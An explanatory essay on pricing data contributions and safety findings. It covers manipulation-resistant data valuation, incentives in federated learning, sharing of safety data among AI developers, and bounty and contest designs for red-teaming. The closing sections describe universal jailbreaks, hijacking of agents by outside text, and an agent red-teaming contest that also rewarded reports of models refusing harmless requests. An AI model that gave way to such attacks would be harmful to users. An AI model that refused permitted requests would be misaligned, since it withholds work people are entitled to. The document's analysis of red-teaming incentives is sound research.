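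Han and colleagues also propose a Robust Shapley value, which gives less weight to small groups. The table shows what each rule would pay in the example. Every rule except leave-one-out pays Ana and Ben $6,000 each if neither copies.

| Rule | Ana, with one copy | Ben | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $8,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Leave-one-out | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Banzhaf | $6,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
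| Banzhaf, rescaled to pay out $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Robust Shapley | $4,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |

Banzhaf and Robust Shapley both remove Ana's profit from copying, but her copying still costs Ben half or more of his income. A competitor might open a second account just to hurt him.

The payments also no longer add up to the value of the pool. Under Banzhaf, the sponsor keeps $3,000 in this case, but in other cases it could owe more than the model is worth. If there were three contributors and the sponsor needed any two of their batches to get the $12,000, Banzhaf would pay each contributor $6,000, or $18,000 in all. Rescaling the payments to add up to the pool's value makes copying profitable again.

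In experiments on two image datasets and a dataset of forest types, Han and colleagues found that a copier's share of the payments grew under Shapley and shrank under Banzhaf and Robust Shapley. Leave-one-out was unreliable because it depends on a single comparison, which random variation in training can easily distort.

The proofs may not carry over to every way of training a language model. Under Tamine and colleagues' formula, a source that appears twice changes the model twice as much. The extra change improves the model if it needed to move further in that direction and harms it otherwise.

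### Splitting a dataset among shell identities

A contributor can also earn more without copying anything, by dividing a dataset among several accounts. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a shell company attack. The attack works when the sponsor treats each account's data as a single unit.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have two equally useful batches. One batch is worth $8,000 to the sponsor, two are worth $12,000, three $14,000 and all four $15,000. If each person uses one account, each gets $7,500. If Ana puts her batches in separate accounts, she gets $8,000 in total and Ben gets $7,000.

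Lee and colleagues prove that splitting pays on average if everyone's data come from the same distribution and

$$U(s+3) - 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) - U(s) > 0$$

where U(s) is the expected value of s items. In words, each additional item must help less than the one before, but the decline must get smaller as the dataset grows. This is a common pattern in machine learning, and it holds in the example, where the gains are $8,000, $4,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

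To solve this, Lee and colleagues calculate a Shapley value for every item and pay each contributor the total for the items they own. Each batch in the example is worth $3,750, so Ana gets $7,500 however she distributes her batches. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies suitable versions of Shapley's four conditions and pays a group the same amount no matter how the other contributors divide their data.

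The drawback is the amount of computation. If a group's value is calculated by adding up existing estimates for individual items, the number of model evaluations grows roughly with the square of the number of items. With Lee and colleagues' algorithm, it grows only slightly faster than the number of items, provided the group makes up a fixed share of the dataset. But a sponsor with 100,000 preference pairs would still need at least on the order of 100,000 evaluations, each of which normally requires training a model.

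The rule also doesn't prevent copying, because a copied item counts as a new item with its own Shapley value. In the earlier example with interchangeable batches, Ana would still get $8,000 by submitting her batch twice.

### Near-copies and paraphrases

A sponsor can delete exact copies, but a contributor could use a language model to paraphrase the same examples. Han and colleagues show that small changes earn a copier little extra if they add little to the model. If each paraphrase adds at most $100 to the value of a group that already contains another version, submitting paraphrases from ten accounts pays at most $1,000 more than submitting exact copies from them, though exact copies already pay well under Shapley.

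Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, try to remove the copies before valuing anything:

1. The sponsor looks for evidence that submitted items are versions of the same thing, such as similar text or a shared source.
2. It links matching items and treats each connected set as one cluster.
3. It replaces each cluster with a representative, so that extra versions don't affect training.
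4. It calculates Shapley or Banzhaf values for the clusters instead of the accounts.
5. It divides each cluster's payment among the accounts that contributed to it.

A contributor then gains nothing by opening false accounts, provided that doing so leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and that the contributor's accounts together get the same share of each cluster as one account would.

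The second condition is easy to break. If Ana's and Ben's batches are so similar that they end up in one cluster, that cluster earns the full $12,000. If the sponsor divides it equally among accounts, Ana can get $8,000 by opening a second account, as before. The sponsor could instead divide the payment in proportion to the number of distinct items each person contributed, but it would need a reliable rule for deciding who owns an item that several accounts submitted.

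Burnat and Davidson tested the method on an artificial classification task with eight contributors. They measured a manipulator's total payment as a multiple of what honesty would have earned:

| Manipulation | Shapley, by account | Shapley, after clustering similar items | Banzhaf, by account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Near-copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
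| Dividing the data among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 0.93 |

Clustering made copying slightly unprofitable but did nothing about splitting, because the split accounts had no items in common. Only information about who owned the accounts solved that problem. Burnat and Davidson also prove that no rule can both pay every reported account its exact Shapley value and prevent people from profiting by using several accounts.

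Merging items too readily can do more harm than the attack it is meant to prevent. When the researchers wrongly merged items at a rate of 40% and divided payments equally among accounts, the manipulator earned 2.46 times the honest amount. The right similarity threshold for merging also varied with the data. On news articles, a threshold of 0.90 (where 1 means identical) removed the gain from near-copies, but 0.95 gave no protection. On one set of images, 0.90 and stricter thresholds all worked.

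The near-copies in these tests were examples with small random changes to their numerical features, not paraphrases that a person or language model had written to avoid detection. Similarity also can't be used to detect copying in preference pairs when the sponsor supplies the prompts and responses, because honest contributors then submit identical text and differ only in which response they choose.

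The sponsor could instead make accounts expensive to open, for example by verifying identities. In the example with interchangeable batches, a second account earns Ana $2,000, a third another $1,000 and a fourth another $600. If each extra account cost $1,500 to open, she would open a second account but not a third.

### Inflating the reported usefulness

Companies that train a model together may not want to hand over their data. In federated learning, each company keeps its data and trains the shared model on its own computers. To calculate Shapley values, the sponsor then has to ask the companies to retrain on chosen parts of their data, but it can't see whether they comply.

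*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company can exploit this after the main model is finished. Suppose Ana's company owns four of the 12 blocks of data in the pool, or a third. Under the Shapley value, a good test result counts in the company's favour if it owns more than a third of the blocks in that test, and against it if it owns less than a third.

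A contributor with four blocks of data can make them appear to have contributed more to the main model without changing that model. If the sponsor asks for a test with three of her blocks and three from other companies, she can secretly use all four of hers to improve the result. If the sponsor asks for a test with one of her blocks and five from other companies, she can corrupt her block to make the result worse.

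In experiments with three companies, the attack raised the attacker's Shapley value by 106% to 210%, depending on how the researchers divided the data. The Banzhaf value, which resisted copying, rose by 81% to 348%. Leave-one-out values rose by more than 5,000%, partly because they started near zero.

Zheng and colleagues' solution, Truth-Shapley, treats all of a company's data as one unit when it calculates the company's total. Every test that affects Ana's total uses either all of her data or none of it, and a better result on a test that uses her data always raises her total. The sponsor can still test separate blocks of her data to divide the total among them, but these tests don't change the total. In the experiments, the attack had no effect.

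The guarantee assumes that companies believe their real data will produce the best results. It also requires giving up some fairness between blocks, since two equally useful blocks can earn different amounts if they belong to different companies.

Truth-Shapley also conflicts with the remedy for shell identities. Lee and colleagues recommend paying each company the sum of the values of its blocks, but Zheng and colleagues' attack on the Shapley value works against that sum. Truth-Shapley values each company's data as a single unit, an approach that shell identities exploit.

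The choice therefore depends on who holds the data. If the sponsor holds all of it, the sponsor can run the tests itself, so overvaluation isn't possible and it can add up the values of individual items. If the data stay with a few well-known organisations, such as hospitals, false identities are less of a concern and Truth-Shapley makes more sense.

### Who chooses the validation set

All of these rules divide whatever value the sponsor measures. Change the validation set, and the same data can earn a different amount.

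Shen and colleagues added random noise to validation examples without changing the training data. The noise moved some validation examples closer to different training examples, which then got the credit. Overall, the values shrank towards zero and fewer training examples had a positive value. The same happened with records of credit card defaults. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the values to match those from a clean validation set, so it helps only if the sponsor has one. They used nearest-neighbour classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ for language models.

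Contributors who know what is in the validation set can also tailor their data to it. If the set consists mostly of short factual questions, a contributor could earn a lot by supplying similar questions, even if the model is already good at them and bad at everything else. Keeping the set secret helps, but contributors who get paid every month can work out which data earned the most. The sponsor would have to replace the validation examples regularly, ideally after contributors had submitted their data.

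Secrecy doesn't help with honest disagreement. Suppose a share p of validation labels favour response A over response B, and the model currently gives A a probability of q. Up to a constant, an influence function values a new label at

$$\text{label for A: } (p-q)(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{label for B: } -(p-q)\,q$$

If 60% of validation labels favour A and the model starts at 50%, a label for A is worth 0.05 and a label for B is worth −0.05. Someone who sincerely prefers B appears to harm the model, and would earn more by claiming to prefer A. A label for B has a positive value only when the model overstates the majority. For example, it is worth 0.07 if the model gives A a probability of 70%. If the sponsor keeps only the majority's answer in the validation set, the share of labels favouring A becomes 100% and every label for B counts as harmful.

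*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* suggests using a validation set that favours concise responses to find labellers who are biased towards long ones. It also suggests using a set labelled by experts to help other labellers judge more like them. That is a sensible way to train people to check medical facts, but on questions of taste or politics it teaches them to report someone else's opinion.

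### Why a fair share doesn't make people honest

Shapley's conditions cover how to divide the value of data that people have already submitted, but not whether those people reported what they thought. Data valuation therefore differs from peer prediction, which aims to make honesty a contributor's best choice.

Paying for usefulness can still discourage bad work when there are right answers. In one of Burnat and Davidson's tests, a contributor who flipped some labels earned 57% of the honest amount under Shapley-based payment. But that result depends on a validation set with correct labels. It also doesn't show that people would work harder for such payments, because all the contributors were simulated.

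The incentive to take care may be weak in any case, because random variation in training can easily hide one labeller's effect on the model. The payment also depends on who else takes part. Ana, for example, would get $12,000 if Ben hadn't contributed and $6,000 if he had. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) averages an item's Shapley value over many pools that the sponsor might have collected, so contributors could know more about their pay in advance. However, the payments might no longer add up to the value of the actual pool.

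As with peer prediction, the payments may be too small to deter a company that wants to steer the model towards its products. The company may not lose any pay if the validation set contains no questions about those products.

The sponsor can't pay the people who label the validation set for how much their labels improve the model, because those labels define what counts as an improvement. It has to get honest answers from them in some other way, such as by hiring experts it trusts or scoring each labeler's answers against the others'.

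## Stopping free-riding when organisations pool data

An organisation that helps build a shared model often wants the model itself more than payment. Shapley-based shares of the proceeds then give it little reason to contribute, because it gets the model whether or not it contributes.

In federated learning, a server sends a model to every member of a group. Each member trains it on its own data and returns the changes, which the server averages before repeating the process. Every member normally receives the finished model. Giving it to everyone makes sense once the data exist, because copying a model costs nothing, but members who expect to receive it anyway collect less data.

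Suppose a model trained on m items has an error of 1/m, and each item costs 0.0001 in the same units. An organisation working alone wants to minimise its loss, meaning error plus cost:

$$\frac{1}{m} + 0.0001\,m$$

It collects 100 items, since any further item would cost more than the improvement is worth, and its loss is 0.02.

Now suppose ten such organisations agree to share everything. Once the pool holds 100 items, no member gains by adding another, so together the ten collect only 100. But each additional item helps all ten, so the group would do best with √(10/0.0001), or about 316 items. If the members divide the work equally, each has a loss of 0.011 with 100 items and 0.0063 with 316.

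Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) prove in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* that when members' costs differ, only the member with the lowest costs contributes any data. In a group of ten, if one member's items cost half as much as everyone else's, that member collects 141 items and the others collect none.

### Accuracy shaping

Karimireddy and colleagues' solution is to give each member a model whose accuracy depends on how much that member contributed. Let a(m) be the accuracy of a model trained on m items, mᵢ* the number of items member i would collect alone, and cᵢ its cost per item. The member receives a model with accuracy

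$$\begin{cases} a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^* \\ a(m_i^*) + (c_i+\varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^* < m_i < m_i^{\max} \\ a\left(\sum_j m_j\right) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{\max} \end{cases}$$

The member needs no reward for contributing up to mᵢ* items, because it would have collected that many anyway, so it gets a model only as accurate as its own data would have produced. Beyond that point, each additional item improves the model it receives by slightly more than the item costs, with ε as the difference, until the model matches the accuracy of the full pooled model at mᵢᵐᵃˣ. The sponsor can produce the weaker models by training on part of the data or adding noise.

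In the example, mᵢᵐᵃˣ is about 195. If the other nine members contribute that much, the tenth faces these choices:

| Items contributed | Error of the model received | Error plus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0200 | 0.0250 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| 150 | 0.0050 | just under 0.0200 |
| 195 | 0.0005 | just under 0.0200 |
| 250 | 0.0005 | 0.0255 |

The rule needs no money because the reward is a better model, which costs the sponsor nothing to provide. In the end, the sponsor doesn't have to withhold anything, since every member contributes enough to get the full model.

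However, the ten members together now collect about 1,949 items, six times the amount that would be best for them. Each member's loss is 0.02, the same as if it worked alone. Karimireddy and colleagues designed the rule to collect as much data as possible, so the whole benefit of cooperation goes into extra data. A sponsor that cared more about the members could offer the full model to anyone who supplied 32 items and no shared data to anyone else. Members would accept, because their loss would fall to 0.0063.

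In both versions, the sponsor has to know how accuracy grows with data and verify what each member pays per item. It also has to treat all items as equally useful and expensive, and it needs some other way to detect fabricated data.

If the sponsor can't verify members' costs, it has to actually withhold quality. Otherwise, members with low costs would claim to have high costs so that the sponsor would expect less from them. Karimireddy and colleagues discourage this lie by giving members who contribute only the amount expected of high-cost members a worse model than the pool could provide. This is wasteful, because an organisation that really does have high costs gets the worse model even though a copy of the better one would be free.

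### RealFM

*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) extends accuracy shaping with a method called RealFM. Members send model updates instead of raw data, and their data can come from different distributions. The sponsor also keeps a fixed fraction of the model's value and pays members from the rest for using more items than they would have alone.

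RealFM also drops the assumption that every percentage point of accuracy is worth the same. One of the value functions that the researchers suggest is

$$\phi(a) = \frac{1}{(1-a)^2} - 1$$

Going from 48% to 49% accuracy is then worth about 0.15, while going from 98% to 99% is worth 7,500.

In tests with 16 simulated members and two image datasets, RealFM increased contributions by up to four orders of magnitude and the sponsor's benefit by up to five, compared with a version that valued accuracy linearly. The steep value function accounts for part of these increases, so they are a poor measure of how much the models improved.

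RealFM still relies on members to state their costs and values honestly. It also assumes that the pooled model is better than any member's own, which may not hold for an organisation with very unusual data.

### Swapping data one for one

Organisations that can exchange raw data have a simpler option. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) propose that each pair of members swap equal numbers of items, up to the size of the smaller collection. If Ana's company collects 30 items and Ben's collects 50, each gives the other 30, so Ana ends up with 60 and Ben with 80.

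When ten members collect equal amounts, a member that collects one item fewer also loses an item from each of the other nine. Free-riding is therefore expensive. In the worked example, any total from 100 to about 316 items can be an equilibrium if the members contribute equally:

| Rule | Total items collected | Loss per member |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 1,000, not shared | 0.020 |
| Share everything | 100 | 0.011 |
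| One-for-one swaps | 100 to 316 | 0.011 to 0.0063 |
| Accuracy shaping | 1,949 | 0.020 |

The largest equilibrium is the best one for every member. Hakim and colleagues propose that a coordinator ask members for their costs and how much they value data, then tell each member how much data to collect to reach that equilibrium. They prove that members gain nothing by lying, as long as the coordinator can enforce the plan.

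Like accuracy shaping, the swap measures how many items a member contributes but not how good they are. A member could collect 30 careful labels, add 20 guesses, and receive 50 careful labels from someone else.

### When the members are competitors

A company may refuse even an equal swap if the data would help a rival take its customers. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, avoid this problem by keeping the models' relative quality fixed. Suppose a large company's model satisfies 40% of its customers and a small company's satisfies 30%. If all the data together would raise the large company's figure by a tenth, to 44%, the small company gets just enough data to raise its own by a tenth, to 33%. Neither gains customers at the other's expense, and both companies' profits rise by a tenth.

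A company might still hide some of its data, which it could then use but its rivals couldn't. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that hiding data never pays under the rule if data have diminishing returns. They calculated the effects for two to ten hypothetical companies using real hotel bookings from Expedia. Profits rose by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains when the prediction task was hard and the companies had similar amounts of data. Returns didn't always diminish in the Expedia data, so hiding some could pay, but it raised a company's profit by at most 0.04% if it acted alone and 1.4% if two companies did it.

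The proof doesn't cover companies that claim to have more data than they do. Colin-Mourre and colleagues argue that having to hand over the data prevents this, but a company could easily produce extra preference labels with a language model.

Competitors can also corrupt what they send. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) begins with a simple case in which each member reports the average of its own data and the server returns the average of the reports. A member can add a large random number to its report, then subtract the effect from the server's answer, so that it learns the honest result while everyone else gets a distorted one. Without a penalty, adding more noise always benefits the member as long as the others make any use of the answer.

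Dorner and colleagues therefore charge members for being far from the group's average, and divide each charge equally among the other members. With N members, reports xᵢ and an average report x̄, member i pays

$$C(x_i-\bar{x})^2 - \frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(x_j-\bar{x})^2$$

Suppose three members report 4, 5 and 9, and C is $1. The average is 6, so the charges are $4, $1 and $9. After the sponsor redistributes the charges, the net result is that the first member receives $1, the second receives $5.50 and the third pays $6.50.

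The payments add up to zero across the group. When everyone is honest and has the same kind of data, all members are equally far from the average in expectation, so each one's expected payment is zero. A member who adds noise to its report increases its own distance from the average much more than anyone else's. In a group of ten, noise with a variance of 1 raises the other members' squared error by 0.01 and the noisy member's expected payment by 0.8C. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if C is above 0.0125, assuming that members measure money and their rivals' errors on the same scale. The method can't work with two members, because both are always equally far from their average.

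In a version without money, the server adds noise to the answers it sends to suspicious members. Dorner and colleagues later found an error in the result for this version while using a language model to translate the paper into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A member that ignores the server's answer loses nothing when the answer is noisy, so it can keep corrupting the answers everyone else receives. The corrected result requires each member to give the server's answer at least some weight.

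The researchers tested the payments on two datasets: FeMNIST, which contains characters handwritten by about 3,600 people, and a set of tweets for sentiment classification. They treated each writer as a member, had a third of them add noise to their updates, and assumed these members wanted only to make the shared model worse. With a large enough penalty, adding almost no noise was the most profitable choice on both datasets.

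However, honest members' payments were not always zero. Under the largest penalty tested on FeMNIST, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 in total, while heavy noise did 0.042 of damage to the model. On Twitter, the figures were 0.034 and 0.079. Some honest members therefore paid substantial amounts just because their data was unusual. Dorner and colleagues warn that such members may stay away, and recommend using the method with firms, not individuals. They also note that a large enough group of colluding members could move the average towards its own reports.

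*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) presents another way to reward members for submitting more data and for submitting it truthfully. The sponsor has to choose numerical features to represent the data, and no single choice is best for every dataset. With preference labels, a contributor might be able to falsify whatever the chosen features don't capture.

### Members who misstate their costs

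A sponsor could penalise every member that contributes less than it would have collected alone. In the worked example, the ten members would then supply 1,000 items, and each would have a loss of 0.011. But the sponsor has to calculate each member's required contribution from the cost that member reports. A member that reports four times its true cost per item would need to supply only 50 items instead of 100.

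Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, combine this penalty with a contest that rewards honesty about costs. Their method, FACT, works as follows:

1. Each member states its cost per item, and the sponsor calculates how much data it should contribute.
2. Members pay a penalty if they contribute a different amount, and a fee that takes away the rest of their benefit from joining.
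3. After training, the sponsor randomly puts the stated costs into groups of three.
4. The member with the middle cost in each group wins a prize of roughly three times the other members' average benefit.

Losers are no worse off than if they had worked alone, and winners do better. The size of the prize depends on the other members' benefits, so a member can improve its chances only by stating a cost more likely to be in the middle.

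The argument for honesty depends on what members believe about their costs. Bornstein and colleagues assume that each member knows nothing about the others' costs and considers its own equally likely to be higher or lower than anyone else's. Such a member expects to win half the time by stating its true cost, and less often by stating a higher or lower one. These beliefs can't all be right, since only one member in three wins. A small hospital that knows its cost is unusually high could improve its chances by stating a lower one, although the sponsor would then expect more data from it.

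In tests with 16 members, FACT reduced their average loss to as little as a third of what they would have had alone on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and a quarter on MNIST (handwritten digits). For ten simulated hospitals training a skin cancer classifier, the loss fell by 66%. Members also did best when they stated their true costs. But the researchers drew the rival costs from a distribution centred on each member's own true cost, so every member's cost was in the middle of the distribution by design. The test therefore doesn't show what members would do if they knew their costs were unusual.

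### Withholding safety data and punishing disagreement

These methods assume that only the members suffer when one of them gets a worse model, but with safety data, other people can suffer too. If a small developer contributes too little to a shared set of attacks on chatbots and gets a weaker filter in return, its users and the public bear much of the harm. Other developers may also be unwilling to let that happen, which would make the threat of a weaker filter less effective. A sponsor could give every developer the safety data and instead withhold something that is less dangerous to go without, such as payments or data that make a chatbot more helpful.

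Harm to outsiders is one argument for accuracy shaping, however. The total of 316 items in the example is best when only the ten members are considered. If errors also did ten times as much harm to the public as to all the members combined, the best total would be about 1,050. A rule that pushes members to collect more than they would want for themselves could then be useful, although the full 1,949 items would still be too many.

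The penalty for deviating from the group transfers less well, because developers may disagree about how a model should behave. Suppose nine developers honestly report that 60% of their contributors prefer response A, and a tenth honestly reports 30%. Under Dorner and colleagues' formula, the tenth pays 0.072C and each of the others receives 0.008C. Like the bonus-penalty rule, the formula penalises honest minorities, and the tenth developer could avoid the charge by falsely reporting 60%.

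The experiments also tested random noise, whereas a developer trying to steer a model would push it consistently in one direction. Dorner and colleagues' analysis of simple averages covers some manipulation of this kind, but their results for training a model over many rounds don't.

One new way to get past a model's safeguards may be worth more than a thousand routine labels, but rules that count items would give more credit to the developer that supplied the labels.

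### How AI developers share safety data

Leading developers already share some safety data through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director (Meserole, 2026). The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement to share information that all its member firms signed in March 2025. Only members can see the shared information, which covers threats from attackers, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards).

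By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update*. The forum had also used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models handle dangerous biological and cyber prompts. Its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and are meant to comply with competition law. Its *Privacy Notice* adds that members may share safety classifiers and, in limited cases, information about users' prompts and models' outputs.

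None of these announcements sets a minimum contribution or a penalty for members that only receive. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes information sharing as typically reciprocal and heavily dependent on trust. Reciprocity and trust may be enough for six large companies that deal with each other repeatedly and can probably tell who contributes. Sharing a jailbreak also takes little effort once a company has found it, so members are more likely to free-ride by searching less than by withholding what they find. Informal trust may be harder to maintain as the group grows, and the forum plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

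The Shared AI Findings Exchange, proposed in August 2026, would impose explicit duties instead. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have four business days to report a security incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. They would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. Deadlines make it harder to withhold a known incident, but they don't reward companies for looking for incidents. A member that monitors its systems less will find fewer incidents to report.

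## Paying for red-team findings

A red-team finding is easier to check than a label because the sponsor can repeat the attack and see whether it works. If the attack works half the time, seven tries give a 99% chance of at least one success. If it works one time in ten, the same chance takes 44 tries.

Deciding what a finding is worth is harder. The sponsor has to judge whether the attack is new or a variant of a known one, and how much harm it could do outside a test. The sponsor also can't easily tell where a contributor didn't look. If a contributor reports no weaknesses after a week, the model may be safe, or the contributor may have looked in the wrong places or not at all.

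### Four ways to pay

| Payment | Advantage | What it tempts contributors to do |
|---|---|---|
| By the hour | Pays for searching areas where nothing turns up | Search slowly, or only where it is easy |
| For each successful attack | Simple, and the sponsor can check it | Repeat easy attacks, or split one weakness into several reports |
| A bounty for the first to report a weakness | Repeats earn nothing | Present an old weakness as new, or hold a finding back until the bounty rises |
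| Prizes for the highest-ranked contributors | The sponsor knows the total cost in advance | Enter under several names, or hide good attacks from rivals until the end |

Suppose Ana can spend a day producing 20 variants of a known attack, or looking for a new kind of weakness with a 10% chance of success. At $50 per successful attack, the variants earn her $1,000 and the search earns $5 on average. A $15,000 bounty for the first person to report the new weakness raises the search's average to $1,500. But if nine other equally able people look for the same weakness, Ana's average falls to $977, and she won't take part if she could earn $1,000 elsewhere.

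Bounties can also encourage people to hoard findings. If Ana has a finding worth $25,000 today and expects the bounty to double next month, waiting pays as long as there is less than a 50% chance that someone else reports the weakness or the developer fixes it first. OpenAI reduced this incentive when it raised its bounties for software security flaws in November 2026. It applied the new amounts to reports still awaiting a decision and paid the difference on awards from the previous 30 days (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

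When pay depends on severity, contributors have a reason to exaggerate it, and the sponsor, which usually makes the final decision, saves money by understating it. Asking for a demonstration of the harm leaves less room for either. OpenAI's security programme pays a multiple of the basic bounty for high-quality reports, and the company says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers see when someone could exploit a flaw and what the impact would be.

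### What happened when Google raised its bounties

The best evidence on reward size comes from software security. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum bounty for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 flaws reported by 487 people.

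The total number of flaws rose by about 13 a month, or 37%. The researchers also looked at two groups of more valuable reports, which overlap:

| Reports | Number per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional quality | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 |

Elasticity, the percentage change in the number of reports divided by the percentage change in the reward, was 1.34 for exceptional reports and 0.24 for severe flaws. Each additional exceptional report cost Google about $16,800, because Google also paid more for reports it would have received anyway. For flaws in the most sensitive systems, the estimated elasticity was 7.24, but the plausible range was 2.2 to 32.4.

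Google didn't choose the date at random, so something else could have caused part of the increase. Wang and colleagues found no clear jump in July beyond the existing trend for all flaws together, but they did find a jump of about 2.3 flaws a month for the most sensitive systems (p = 0.028). Two other Google programmes that kept their rewards the same had no significant change, which makes a general rise in bug hunting less likely. However, Google's own reviewers decided which reports were exceptional, and they may have applied the label differently after the rewards rose.

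With the higher rewards, a small group of unusually productive newcomers joined and experienced participants found more of the valuable flaws, but the total number of newcomers each month didn't increase. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report flaws they come across by chance, while a few professionals go where the pay is best. Some of the new professionals may have come from other companies' programmes, which would then have lost some of the work Google gained.

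### The 2025 agent red-teaming challenge

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios and 22 models, whose names the contestants couldn't see. Sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

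Of the $171,800 in prizes, $86,000 went to rankings by total successes, $45,000 to other prizes for quantity, and $40,800 to other categories, according to Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*. The contest also rewarded speed and the first success against a particular model and behaviour. Contestants could also win prizes for flagging cases where a model refused harmless requests, which gave them a reason to report excessive caution as well as harm.

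For the main rankings, a success counted only once for each contestant, model and behaviour, so contestants couldn't raise their rank by repeating a successful attack. Ties went to the faster contestant, which discouraged waiting. But another contestant could still earn credit for the same attack, and so could the same contestant using a second account, if the organisers didn't detect it.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, an average of 64 for each combination of model and behaviour. The organisers then used a stricter AI judge and kept up to five attacks per combination for a private test set of 4,700. Prizes came to about $3 per success, or $37 per attack in the test set. Gray Swan paid only 161 people, about $1,070 each on average, and more than nine in ten contestants received no prize money.

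An AI system made the first decision on each attack, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Contestants had reason to appeal wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances, so errors probably inflated the number of successes. The stricter judge would have removed some of the wrongly accepted attacks from the test set.

The US standards agency NIST reported that a later Gray Swan contest drew more than 250,000 attempts from over 400 people, who broke all 13 target models at least once. In October 2026, the company launched a contest with $300,000 in prizes. Its chief executive told Kahn (2026) that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because models are more robust and testing agents takes more technical skill (*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The company now offers beginner challenges, training certificates and a route into paid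 testing, which may keep people involved even if they rarely win prizes.

### Bounties at AI companies

AI companies generally pay for a narrower set of findings than contests do. One common target is a universal jailbreak, a single prompt or method that gets past a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions.

| Programme | Highest reward | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed set of biology safeguards |
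| OpenAI safety bounty | $7,500 | Mainly agents that cause harm or leak information; jailbreaks excluded |
| OpenAI security bounty | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Security flaws in its software |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | $35,000 | New jailbreaks that work on a fixed set of biology questions |
| Google AI bounty | $20,000 | Harmful actions, data leaks and similar flaws; jailbreaks excluded |

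In July 2026, OpenAI raised its biology bounty from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned it from a temporary programme into an ongoing private one. Contributors have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Under the earlier terms, set out in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the full reward went to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five test questions without triggering moderation. The confidentiality agreement under those terms covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

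Confidentiality keeps dangerous methods from spreading, but it also stops contributors from building a reputation on their findings, and reputation is part of the reward for many people in security. OpenAI decides whether to give smaller awards for partial successes, so someone who has answers to four questions out of five doesn't know what reporting them would earn, and may hold them back while trying for the fifth.

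Anthropic has offered similar bounties since at least 2024, when the maximum was $15,000, according to *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. That year, attacks had to be new and get answers to a set number of harmful questions. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of a system it hadn't yet released, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

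OpenAI's safety bounty, announced in March 2026, is open to the public. Attacks in which outside text hijacks a user's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. This makes reports easier to check, but it excludes an attack that works on one agent in ten, which could still harm 100 users out of 1,000.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises this threshold and the programme's payouts. OpenAI had rewarded only six findings, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. It didn't publish which reports it had rejected or why. The post gives the robustness of OpenAI's systems, which it considers already fairly high, as the most likely explanation, but adds that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. Without the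 number of reports and the reasons for rejection, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied. In July it changed the separate biology bounty, addressing the post's complaint that the programme lasted only about three months, but it kept the confidentiality agreement and its discretion over partial awards. The gap between safety and security rewards also remains large. When the safety bounty launched, Tom Quinn reported a maximum of $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security flaws. If professionals respond to pay as they seem to have done at Google, the best of them will look for security flaws instead.

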